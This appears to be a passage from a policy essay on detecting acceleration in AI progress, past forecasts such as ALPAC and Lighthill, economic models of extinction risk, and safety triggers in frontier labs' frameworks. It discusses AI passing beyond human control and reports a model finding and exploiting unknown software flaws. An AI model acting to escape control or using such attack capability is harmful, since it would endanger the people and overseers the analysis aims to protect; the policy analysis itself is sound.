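What happens after an acceleration depends on its cause. If a company has trained one much larger model, the pace should return to normal once it can no longer afford such increases. If AI is doing more of the research, each better model may speed up development of the next. The index would give the same reading in both cases, so officials need other data to tell them apart. Todd looked at revenue and chip prices as well as benchmarks, and these were ambiguous too. Revenue was accelerating mainly because Anthropic had caught up with OpenAI, and rising compute prices could mean that algorithms were improving faster than the supply of chips.

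Figures on compute would help most. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 15 points, which implies that tripling it adds about 7. A company that trained a single model with three times the expected compute could therefore set off the 4-point alarm without improving its research. An official who knew about the extra compute could subtract those 7 points before deciding whether anything else had changed.

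## How past forecasts and official judgements of AI progress turned out

Policy depends on future AI progress as well as recent changes in its pace, and governments have been trying to predict that progress since the 1960s. American and British officials each concluded that a line of AI research had stalled, and research funding fell sharply. In the 1980s Japan, Britain and the United States spent heavily on AI because they expected a breakthrough.

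### ALPAC and machine translation

By 1964 the US Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Science Foundation had funded research on machine translation, mainly from Russian, for about a decade. They asked for advice from the National Academy of Sciences, whose Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) reported in November 1966. Hutchins (1996) reviews the committee's findings in *ALPAC*.

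The committee saw no shortage of translators. One federal service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in a typical month. The Air Force's machine system took 109 days to deliver a document, mainly because of the correction and production work after translation, while outside contractors took at least 65 days. Uncorrected machine output was so slow to read that human translation was cheaper for any document with more than 20 readers. The committee concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation".

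Hutchins agrees with the committee that the quality was poor and did not justify the spending. The committee had much weaker evidence about the trend. It compared output from four systems of the time with sentences from a 1954 demonstration and remarked that the older sentences read better. But the demonstration was designed for a small set of chosen sentences, while the later systems, two of them still prototypes, had to translate general scientific text without preparation. This harder test made quality appear to have declined over ten years of work.

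The National Academy of Sciences' *Language and Machines* (1966) opens with a letter explaining that some reviewers feared research on language would stop. The committee did not want that, so its chairman, John Pierce, proposed spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on computational linguistics, the study of language with computers. This was more a year than the failed translation programme had received. The committee counted $20 million in government spending on machine translation and related subjects over ten years, or $2 million a year. Hutchins thinks the total for translation research alone was closer to $12 million to $13 million.

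After the ALPAC report, policymakers and the public believed that machine translation did not work. Substantial US government funding stopped for about twenty years, though a few projects had already ended and others lasted into the 1970s. Research continued in Europe and Japan, and Hutchins, in *Machine Translation*, dates the field's revival to the 1980s. He faults ALPAC for considering only federal agencies' need to translate Russian documents, when businesses around the world also needed translation. The committee judged the existing systems correctly, but its assessment was no guide to what another twenty years of research would produce.

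### The Lighthill report

Britain's Science Research Council faced growing requests for AI money, including pressure from Edinburgh to buy an expensive American computer. It asked Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside the field, for an independent view. Lighthill spent 39 working days on the report, according to expenses that Agar found in Lighthill's papers (*What is science for?*, 2020). Agar also found that the council had given Lighthill a preliminary steer, so the report was less independent than it appeared.

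The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) divides AI into practical automation, computer models of the brain, and a "bridge" between them that consisted mostly of building robots. Lighthill saw respectable but disappointing progress in the first two and very little in the third. He blamed the "combinatorial explosion". If a program has ten choices at every step, looking six steps ahead means examining a million sequences, and a computer ten times as fast can look only one step further in the same time. He observed that programs succeeded only when people had supplied them with a great deal of knowledge about the particular problem.

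Some of his scepticism proved justified. Scientists had written to him predicting an all-purpose, human-scale intelligence in the 1980s and machines that surpassed people by 2000, and he suggested comparing such claims with how earlier ones had turned out. But he was wrong to think that recognising handwriting was "completely out of reach". He also cited the American review of machine translation and said that no later development had undermined its conclusion, but most of the American funding had gone, so little research remained that could have undermined it.

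Bushell (2025), in *Brain boxes*, writes that British funding for basic AI research dried up quickly after the Lighthill report. The academic establishment lost confidence in the field for almost a decade. It is harder to say how much of this Lighthill caused. According to Bushell, the Edinburgh department was already quarrelling over administration and access to computers, and one of its leading scientists had left in 1970. Lighthill claimed in 1982 that the reorganisation after his report had helped AI work there to flourish. Still, the council had let one outsider's short survey weigh heavily on a decision about long-term research, and Britain was soon paying to rebuild the field.

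### Japan's Fifth Generation project and the replies

In 1982, by contrast, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build computers that could reason from stored knowledge, using many processors at once and programming based on formal logic. According to an evaluation written as the project ended (Shapiro, 1992), it aimed to build systems for the main computer applications of the next decade, so it relied on a forecast of demand as well as technology. The project received ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million (Ishikawa, 1993, *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*).

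By 1992 the computer industry had gone in another direction. Japan's Fifth Generation project had missed many of its goals and failed to produce technology that Japanese companies wanted, according to a New York Times report from that June, reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*. The government offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners. Japan's willingness to stay with a long-term plan, normally an advantage, had kept it on a path that seemed sensible in 1982 but no longer did.

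The project did train engineers. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, judged its economic impact up to then to be "probably close to zero", but thought it unfair to judge basic research that way so soon and expected large benefits eventually. That is a reasonable defence of a research programme, but the forecast that these machines would dominate computing in the 1990s was still wrong.

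Other governments reacted to Japan's announcement years before anyone could see results. In April 1983, the British industry secretary responded to a committee that had met because of the "increasing threat of overseas competition" (Hansard, 1983). The resulting Alvey Programme cost £350 million, of which the government paid £200 million. It brought AI back into favour under the name "intelligent knowledge-based systems", which AI's academic supporters chose partly to avoid the stigma of the Lighthill report.

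Luke Georghiou, who helped to evaluate the Alvey programme, reports in *To every thing there is a season* (2018) that it largely met its technical aims and built a large research community. But few companies could or would use the results, and the leading British participants, such as GEC and Plessey, continued to lose ground. Ministers disliked funding work close to the market, so the programme paid for early research and did little about training, customers or long-term investment. One project stalled because its contract required British hardware, which was reportedly much worse than the alternative.

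US companies formed a research consortium in Texas, and the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, began its Strategic Computing program, partly in response to Japan. DARPA planned to build self-driving military vehicles, an assistant for pilots and software for managing naval battles. It spent over $1 billion on the program between 1983 and 1993, according to War on the Rocks, more than twice what Japan had spent on the project that had alarmed the agency.

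The programme's goals kept changing. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology*, a review of a history of the programme, cites at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme. After about 1990 the programme disappeared into a wider supercomputing effort that had little to do with machine intelligence. The reviewer still thinks it is misleading to call the programme a failure, because some of its research could pay off decades later, as earlier DARPA work on networks did with the internet. *ARPA and SCI*, another review of the same history, suggests that many of the goals were not yet achievable, even with more money.

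Both replies relied on Japan's plan as evidence of what Japan would achieve. A yearly baseline of what Japanese machines could do might have reduced the alarm, or at least shown how little of the plan had been achieved.

### Forecasts since 2020

Recent forecasters have given probabilities and dates, which makes their mistakes easier to measure. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament for AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records on other questions. On average, the experts gave an 8.6% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The institute's newer expert panel has also underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, and on METR's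 80% time horizon.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research during 2027 and progress accelerating sharply. The scenario overestimated the pace of progress in 2025. When the AI Futures Project graded its predictions for that year, the measured quantities had moved at roughly two thirds of the predicted pace. At that rate, an event the scenario placed two years ahead would take three. This error is smaller than the tournament's, and the predictions were clear enough for anyone to check.

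Forecast dates for more distant milestones have moved much more. On Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from the public, the median date for the first general AI system moved decades earlier between 2020 and 2023, to the early 2030s, and has since moved in both directions. AI Futures pushed its dates back during 2025 and brought them forward again in spring 2026. When the research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2022, they gave even odds of machines outperforming people at every task by 2060. A year later, the date was 2047. Nobody can tell yet which of these dates was closest, but a forecast that moves 13 years in one year is a poor basis for a timetable.

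### Why experts are decades apart

Part of the disagreement comes from definitions. In 2023 AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2116, 69 years later than the median for every task. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be fairly close. The gap suggests that many researchers have no settled date and respond to the wording of the question.

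Other milestones do differ. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* distinguishes an AI that fully automates coding from one that beats the top human experts at virtually all mental work. Its illustrative example puts 1.5 years between the two if nobody slows development. Someone who doubts that coding ability carries over to other work could accept the same date for the first but expect the second decades later.

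Some surveys add to the confusion by asking for a date on the assumption that advanced AI arrives this century. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that it does, and gives a median date of 2050 if so. She sees only a 35% chance that it arrives by 2050, so her unconditional median is later. A headline that reports her answer as "2050" overstates her confidence that advanced AI will arrive by then.

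Forecasters also disagree about method. Some extend a measured trend until it reaches a chosen level. Others start from how similar hopes turned out in the past, as Lighthill did, or from obstacles that no benchmark measures. Extrapolation also requires judgement, though it looks more objective, because someone has to decide which level counts as the milestone. For example, extending the trend in METR's time horizons cannot establish when AI will be able to do every job, because nobody knows what horizon that would require.

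The largest source of disagreement may be whether automated research compounds. In the simple model described earlier, that depends on whether *r*, the return to research effort, is above one. The table shows how long it would take to reach a milestone 10 or 20 doublings away if AI already did all the research, the first doubling took four months, and ideas got harder to find at the rate assumed in that example.

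| | 10 doublings (about 1,000 times better) | 20 doublings (about a million times better) |
|---|---|---|
| *r* = 1.25 | 1.7 years | 2 years |
| *r* = 1 | 3.3 years | 6.7 years |
| *r* = 0.75 | 8.2 years | 55 years |

Two forecasters could agree on everything AI can do today and still make forecasts half a century apart, because they disagree about *r*, a number that nobody has measured well. The definition of the milestone matters a great deal if *r* is below one, but hardly at all if *r* is well above one, because the second ten doublings then take only a few months. The AI Futures Project calls itself "highly uncertain" about how fast this stage would go, and runs its model separately with two authors' median estimates.

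### When progress seems to stall

A government can also make a mistake by reading too much into a pause in AI progress. Leicht (2024), in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, argues that a plateau would make policymakers complacent just as risks were building up. Progress might stall because investors lost patience or researchers needed a new technique. With nothing alarming in the news, support for regulation would fade, and industry would press for fewer rules to revive progress. People who had warned of rapid progress would lose credibility, even if their next warning was right.

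Meanwhile, chips would keep getting cheaper, so whoever found the next technique could immediately use far more compute. By Cunningham and colleagues' estimate, if effective compute had grown tenfold during a plateau, the first model to use it could be about a year's normal progress ahead of earlier models. Leicht adds that businesses already used to AI would adopt the new systems faster, leaving less time to find their flaws while the stakes were low.

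The 1970s support Leicht's point about credibility: Lighthill used the "lamentable failure" of inflated predictions against the whole field. The rest of Leicht's argument is less certain. Reasoning models appeared the month after his article and progress sped up, so the last two years have not tested his argument. The build-up of cheap compute may also be smaller than he expected, because AI companies now buy so many of the advanced chips that a slump in AI would probably slow chip development too. Some plateaus also last, so a government that expected a leap after every pause would keep costly restrictions in place for a danger that might be decades away.

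He wants governments to avoid overstating what the next models will do, and to fund regulators who can follow the field through quiet periods as well as busy ones. This advice applies whichever kind of pause it is. ALPAC's chairman had asked for something similar in 1966, a modest research budget that would outlast the disappointment.

### How far ahead a government can plan

Forecasts that extend measured trends by a few months have the best record. Epoch's straight-line forecast predicted GPT-6 Astra's score well, and its 90% interval spanned only about seven and a half months of normal progress. That is precise enough to schedule tests or to decide when a safety rule needs review. Even these forecasts fail when the pace changes, as the UK institute found with its estimate for cyber tasks, but the error shows up soon enough for officials to correct it.

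Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive have no comparable record, since none of the dates has passed, and the surveys show how easily the dates change. Officials could still use the range of dates to test whether a plan would work both if human-level AI arrived in three years and if it took thirty. Japan's planners in 1982 considered only one version of what computing would be like in 1992. Checking each year whether customers still wanted that kind of machine would have let them change the plan before spending most of the money.

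## Weighing action taken too early against action taken too late

An unusual reading leaves a government unsure whether it faces real danger. It may act when there is no danger, or wait when there is. Decision theory has a simple rule for comparing these two mistakes.

### How likely the danger has to be

Let *C* be the cost of acting when there is no danger, such as lost income or delayed medicines. Let *H* be the harm that acting prevents when the danger is real, minus the cost of acting. If the probability of danger is *p*, acting is worth *pH* − (1 − *p*)*C* on average, compared with doing nothing. This is positive when

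*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that AI progress has become dangerous, and they have an alarm that goes off in 80% of dangerous cases and 20% of harmless ones. Out of 100 such situations, ten would be dangerous, and the alarm would go off in eight of them. It would also go off in 18 of the 90 harmless ones. Eight of the 26 alarms would be real, so the probability of danger after an alarm is about 31%. If the alarm does not go off, the probability falls to two in 74, or about 3%.

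| *H* compared with *C* | Probability needed to act | After an alarm (31%) | After no alarm (3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | Wait | Wait |
| 9 times | 10% | Act | Wait |
| 49 times | 2% | Act | Act |

The alarm affects the decision only if *H* is between 2.25 and 36 times *C*. If *H* is lower, even an alarm is too little evidence to justify acting, and if it is higher, officials should act even without an alarm. It therefore makes sense to estimate what a measure would cost before paying for a better alarm.

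The rule applies to each measure separately. Asking a company for extra tests imposes a small burden, and a regulator can withdraw the request a month later, so fairly weak evidence can justify it. Halting all frontier training would need much stronger evidence, unless it also prevented far more harm. IFP applies similar reasoning to automated research, recommending measures that target serious and irreversible harms and that have few downsides or bring other benefits even if the risk turns out to be low.

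*H* covers only the harm that the measure prevents, so it is easy to overstate by counting all the harm that the danger could do. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) makes this point about Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for AI research. He supposes that six more generations of models would put AI beyond human control, in which case the six waits would delay the disaster by only 84 days. *H* would be larger if researchers used those days to make the next model safer.

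### Learning about harm by waiting or by using AI

The rule takes *p* as given, but officials can try to learn more before they decide. Economists disagree about whether this is a reason to slow down.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be harmful, and some of the sectors that adopted it will then be unable to switch back. The longer society goes without a disaster, the less likely one seems. In the paper's main example, the probability of a disaster starts at 20%, and a disaster, if there is going to be one, takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability falls to about 8%, and after 40 years it falls to about 3%.

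The sectors where harm would be mildest should therefore adopt first, and the others should follow as the probability of harm falls. One example assumes severe damage, worth one to five times a sector's output, and a 50% chance that a sector can't switch back. Under those assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%. The better technology should spread more slowly because, in this model, its capacity for harm grows along with its benefits. Faster growth also puts more of the benefits far in the future, so a short delay gives up relatively little.

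This assumes that society learns at the same speed no matter how few sectors use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that harms are discovered only through use. His model has two periods. In each, AI brings a benefit *b* and, with probability *p*, also does damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. The more widely people use AI in the first period, the more likely regulators are to discover the damage before the second.

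A regulator who could learn nothing would allow AI if *p* were below *b*/*d*. This is the earlier rule applied to a ban, since banning harmless AI costs *b* and banning harmful AI saves *d* − *b*. A regulator who can learn from use, and can withdraw AI if it proves harmful, should allow it if

*p* < (1 + *w*)*b* / (*d* + *wb*)

where *w* is the weight given to the second period. (Gans's draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but his own payoffs give a plus.) If the damage is four times the benefit and *w* is 0.9, the limit rises from 25% to about 39%. At 35%, AI does more harm than good on average in the first period, but regulators find out whether to keep it.

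Gans is more cautious when nobody can reverse adoption. With the same numbers, immediate full adoption is best in his model only if the probability of harm is below about 15%. At 25%, society should start at half the full rate. This is closer to Acemoglu and Lensman's gradual adoption, though for Gans the information comes from early use.

Which model fits depends on the harm. Regulators may not discover that hiring software is biased until employers use it, but they can then order employers to stop. Testers, however, can find out whether an AI model helps people build weapons before it is released to the public. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of Gans's argument, argues that the case for a pause depends on whether we can learn about the harms during it. A middle course is to release AI to a limited group first. In *Regulating Artificial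 Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that a regulator choose between immediate release and a controlled trial, then use the trial's results to decide whether to release or withdraw the system.

Neither model fits automated AI research well, because companies use their AI systems for research before the public can adopt them. Slowing adoption by banks and hospitals would do little to reduce the risk from automated research, and regulators would learn little about that risk if adoption sped up.

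### How much risk the benefits could justify

Some people fear that advanced AI could kill everyone, which would leave nobody to learn from the mistake. Jones (2023) asks in *The A.I. Dilemma* how large a risk of extinction the benefits of AI could justify. In his first model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, but each year of use carries a fixed risk of extinction. Society should keep using AI as long as the growth rate divided by the yearly risk exceeds the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts that value at about six for an average American today.

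If the yearly risk is 2%, the ratio is five, so society should stop at once. If the risk is 1%, the ratio is ten, and society should continue until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten years' consumption. How long this takes depends on how quickly extra income loses its value to people. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to welfare, people have to become 55 times richer, which takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three risk of extinction. If extra income loses its value faster, so that welfare approaches a ceiling (a risk aversion of 2, in economists' terms), society should stop after 4.5 years, with a total risk of 4%. Jones describes the yearly risks as "completely made up", so how much the answer changes with the assumptions matters more than any particular answer.

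Jones's second model has a one-time risk of extinction when society adopts AI. With a risk aversion of 2, growth of 10% a year justifies a risk of up to 4.9%, and even infinite income justifies only 7.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, 10% growth justifies a risk of up to 29%. In his models, extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra income does.

Jones's analysis leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk* (Houlden, 2024) extends it to include pauses. Houlden later found an error in the code, and in the corrected analysis a pause is the better choice in some cases.

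In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) treats longer life as the main benefit of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and allows for waiting. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a fatal condition. About 170,000 people already die every day. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could extend this to 1,400 by keeping death rates at those of healthy 20-year-olds. Under these assumptions, launching it immediately would raise life expectancy unless the risk of killing everyone was above 97%.

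This compares launching now with never launching. Waiting may be better than either if safety research lowers the risk every year, but in Bostrom's model a person has about a 2.5% chance of dying during each year of waiting. The table shows how long Bostrom would wait.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
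| 10% | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very slow safety progress usually favours an early launch because waiting reduces the risk so little. Fast progress also keeps the wait short because the risk soon becomes small.

If the risk of human extinction from superintelligence falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch it under Bostrom's formula is when the risk reaches about 19%, whether it started at 50% or 99%. Few governments would knowingly accept a one-in-five chance of human extinction, probably because they care about things this model omits. The model counts only the interests of people alive now, so it gives no weight to the loss of all future generations. When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he emphasised that other important factors would matter too. He also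 notes in the paper his earlier finding that, if future generations count, even very long delays could in theory be worthwhile when they reduce the risk of extinction.

In *full speed ahead*, Häggström calls Bostrom's position accelerationist and finds it abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In his more detailed models, he often finds it best to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it, because he expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers have the actual system to study. If researchers can test the system, the best plan is to launch it early when it keeps passing and wait longer when it keeps failing.

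### The assumptions that decide the answer

Acemoglu and Lensman disagree with Gans mainly about how society learns. Jones and Bostrom differ mostly over how much longer people would live. Jones's optimistic case doubles life expectancy, while Bostrom's multiplies the years people have left by 35. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40 people have left, Bostrom's limit on acceptable risk would drop from 97% to 33%. A government that used the higher figure would be relying on a medical forecast with no track record.

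In Jones's model, giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on how AI affects lifespans. With infinite income and a risk aversion of 2, the extra weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if lifespans stay the same. If AI halves the death rate, the extra weight raises it from 30% to 91%, because future generations would live longer too.

### When waiting is worth its price

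Option value is the benefit of being able to decide later, with better information. Suppose that, for the alarm described earlier, *H* is 20 times *C* and the chance of danger is 10%. Acting at once is then worth 1.1*C* on average. If the delay does no harm, waiting and acting only if the alarm goes off is worth more, 1.42*C* on average, because officials avoid most of the needless interventions.

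But if *H* shrinks by half during the wait, waiting is worth only 0.62*C*, and officials should act now. In this example, waiting is better only if at least 80% of *H* remains. A change of pace takes months to show up against a baseline, so some of *H* may already be gone by the time officials detect it. In the extreme case, Barnett's closing window, a later government has the evidence it wanted but can no longer act on it.

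A temporary restriction can avoid much of this loss. If it loses a tenth of *C* and keeps *H* intact while officials wait, the plan is worth 1.32*C*, which is better than either a permanent restriction now or waiting while half of *H* disappears. The restriction has to be easy to lift, and the wait has to produce evidence that could change the decision. Another year of rising ECI scores might not help if officials mainly need to know whether they can control the models.

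A government cannot assume that postponing AI is always the reversible choice, because someone who dies waiting for a treatment that the technology could have provided cannot benefit from a better decision later.

### The case against delay

About 62 million people die each year, based on Bostrom's daily figure. If advanced AI could prevent 1% of those deaths, a one-year delay would mean about 620,000 more deaths. The economic losses could last much longer than the delay. If AI would raise growth from 2% to 3.8%, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's faster case, a one-year delay would leave income about 1.8% lower in every later year. Delay could also prolong other dangers. McAleese (2022) argues in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that superintelligence could reduce the risk from technologies such as synthetic biology, so postponing it lowers total risk only if the risk from AI is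 large enough compared with the other risks.

Even the prospect of regulation can discourage useful work. Gans cites research finding that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after it became possible that product liability would be extended. Restrictions may also outlast the reason for them. Bostrom describes how officials could keep postponing a launch, each time preferring a little more safety. An international body with broad discretion might be especially prone to this, since no competitor would force it to decide. He also warns that a pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people less willing to accept a later one that would do more good.

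The harm from a delay depends on what the government delays. A limit on training new frontier models would still let hospitals use existing ones. Bostrom himself doubts that near-superintelligent systems would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments need clinical trials. Delaying frontier training by a few months could therefore cause far fewer deaths than banning medical AI. A permanent halt, however, would also prevent all the later benefits.

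### The case for acting early

A government can lift a mistaken restriction, though it cannot recover everything lost while the restriction was in force. But it cannot undo human extinction, and it may be unable to retrieve a dangerous model that someone has copied. In a separate working paper, Gans finds that making companies liable for harm often works better than restricting them in advance. But liability requires a victim who can sue and a company that can pay, and a large enough disaster may leave neither.

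Waiting also lets companies set the pace when they bear only part of the potential harm. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies in this position adopt the new technology too early, sometimes starting in the most dangerous sectors. The pace without intervention isn't necessarily the right one, so waiting can be as risky as imposing a restriction.

Häggström thinks slowing down is not enough. He compares AI companies to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who should stop rather than slow from 90 km/h to 50. The comparison is persuasive if catastrophe is close and stopping would let researchers understand the danger better. It is weaker if they can learn what makes advanced AI dangerous only by building it. Bostrom's proposal for a late pause is partly based on this assumption. Governments could still act early by preparing to stop, which would sacrifice much less than stopping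 now.

Such preparation might protect AI's benefits. IFP warns that if serious harm comes first, public anger could produce badly designed rules, such as a broad ban on data centres. Such a ban would slow AI research and take away computing power that people could use to solve other problems.

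## Rules that turn a measurement into a decision

A trigger is a reading, agreed in advance, that starts a stated policy response or a formal review. With triggers, a government can choose its response before an emergency, while it still has time to consult. Regulators already use triggers in banking, economic policy and flood defence, and their experience shows that good ones are hard to choose.

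### Bank capital, recessions and floods

After the financial crisis of 2008, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, wanted banks to build up extra capital during lending booms. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. The committee's *Guidance for National Authorities Operating the Countercyclical Capital Buffer* (2010) bases the extra amount on the credit gap, which is how far the ratio of private credit to GDP stands above its long-run trend. Banks need no extra capital up to a gap of 2 percentage points. The requirement then rises in a straight line to 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets at a gap of 10 points, where it stops:

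buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8

A gap of 6 points therefore means a buffer of 1.25%.

The formula is simple, but officials can't measure the gap reliably in real time. Edge and Meisenzahl (2011), in *The Unreliability of Credit-to-GDP Ratio Gaps in Real Time*, compared the gap that American officials could have calculated in each quarter with the gap calculated from later data. The revisions were as large as the gap. Most of the revision arose because the end of a trend line moves when new data arrive, and little came from corrections to old figures. If officials measure a gap of 6 and later data revise it to 2, banks will have raised capital that the rule would not have required under the revised figure.

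A baseline for AI has the same weakness, because the trend is least certain for the latest readings, which officials care about most. A long lending boom also raises the trend, so the gap can shrink while lending is still excessive. An AI rule can avoid this second problem by comparing the current pace with the pace in a fixed past period.

National authorities use the Basel Committee's formula as a guide, but they also consider other evidence and can set a different buffer if they explain why. They usually give banks up to a year's notice before raising the buffer, but they can lower it immediately, as the Bank of England did in March 2020.

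In *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals* (2019), the economist Claudia Sahm proposed that the US government automatically send money to households, without waiting for Congress, when the three-month average of the unemployment rate is at least half a percentage point above its low of the previous 12 months. Speed matters because official confirmation of a recession can come late. The committee that dates American recessions announced only in December 2008 that one had begun a year earlier. Unemployment figures suit an automatic rule because they come out every month and change little afterwards. But the rule gave a signal in the summer of 2024, and the economy kept growing. Although Sahm had doubted that signal, because part of the rise in unemployment came from more people looking for work, an automatic programme would still have sent the money.

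The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* plan (2012) deals with a slower danger, rising sea levels around London. It sets out different flood defences for different amounts of sea-level rise, and the agency monitors ten indicators to see which it will need. To find the date by which they have to decide, officials estimate when the existing defences will stop being adequate and subtract the time needed to plan and build new ones. In 2023 the agency brought forward the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050.

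The same subtraction works for AI. Suppose officials consider a time horizon of 160 hours dangerous and need eight months to prepare a restriction. If the horizon doubles every four months, they have to start preparing at 40 hours. But if the doubling time falls to two months just as they start, AI will reach 160 hours when the preparations are only half finished. A trigger for AI therefore needs a larger safety margin than one for sea level, because the rate of sea-level rise does not suddenly double.

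### Levels of compute and capability

Most legal triggers for AI rules are now levels of training compute. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that the model will reach it. The developer must then test the model for serious risks, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that the model is not dangerous enough to qualify, and the Commission can change the figure.

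California's SB 53 sets its compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later rounds of training. Only developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework. Lawfare notes that New York's RAISE Act has a similar revenue condition, meant to spare smaller companies, though startups dispute that it does.

The great advantage of compute as a trigger is that a regulator can find out about a model before it exists, because a company knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before starting it. But as Barnett described, better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less compute, and eventually without notifying anyone. A company can also stay below the level by using less compute to train the model and more to run it. These weaknesses would matter more if the laws banned models above the level, but crossing it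 only starts a set of duties, so a mistake in either direction does relatively little harm.

Companies' own safety policies rely more on levels of dangerous capability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that have published such policies, and METR's original 2024 review found capability thresholds in every policy it studied. Direct tests provided the evidence that GPT-6 Astra had crossed OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattack. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better* reports that, without its production safeguards, Astra scored 100% on a benchmark for turning known software flaws into working attacks, up from 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI released Astra anyway, in a version meant to refuse the more advanced requests.

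Capability levels are more directly related than compute to the harm that governments want to prevent, but a tester can confirm them only once the model exists. A company that wants an earlier warning must also set a lower level. Capability tests are also easier to game than a compute count.

### Multiples of past progress

Several companies and researchers have defined thresholds as multiples of an earlier pace of progress, because a model's capability level does not show how fast capabilities are improving.

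Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety framework, took this approach in 2024. It set a threshold that the company would cross if it observed or projected two years' worth of growth in effective compute within one year. Anthropic based this on the average pace from early 2018 to early 2024, which it estimated at roughly 35-fold a year, so the trigger was a one-year increase of about 1,000-fold. The trigger depends heavily on that estimate, and the annual growth rates of 10-fold to 50-fold calculated earlier would put it anywhere from 100-fold to 2,500-fold.

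Anthropic's current test is whether AI has doubled the pace of progress, and METR's investigation shows how hard that is to apply. METR's Ajeya Cotra, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. But METR estimated the pace at 1.9 times the old one and attributed only about 80% of the increase to AI. Since 80% of 0.9 is 0.72, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times. The same calculation on METR's confidence interval gives a range from 1.4 to 2.4. Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold therefore depends on how strictly one reads the requirement that AI caused the doubling.

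Anthropic's McCandlish promised on 5 November that the company would report where it stood against its policy, according to ETV Bharat. Crossing the threshold would not necessarily stop development. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by an Anthropic employee about this year's rewrite, acknowledges a move away from "hard commitments". It adds that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had said it might if other developers did not make similar commitments.

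OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released at this level.

Critical means that AI research is fully automated. The framework gives two signs of this. One is an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. The other is a generation of progress, such as that from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, or about four weeks, with that pace lasting for several months. At Critical, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Requiring the pace to last prevents one lucky month from causing a halt. But OpenAI calls the second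 sign a lagging indicator, which is a serious defect in a trigger, because after three months at that pace the company would have three new generations of models.

Davidson (2025), in *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, proposes a limit on how much AI speeds up software progress, and a warning threshold below it. The paper, a self-described rough research note for Forethought, treats AI that triples the pace of software progress as very dangerous. At that pace, a company that used to halve its training compute requirements every 12 months would halve them every four. The warning threshold is twice the pace of 2020 to 2023. Davidson proposes that a company measure its progress every two months and pause if it has made three years' worth in 18 months, plausibly because of AI, unless it has strong protections in place. Using a period as long as 18 months makes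 a fluke less likely, but if AI is very probably the cause, a year's worth in six months would be enough to trigger the pause.

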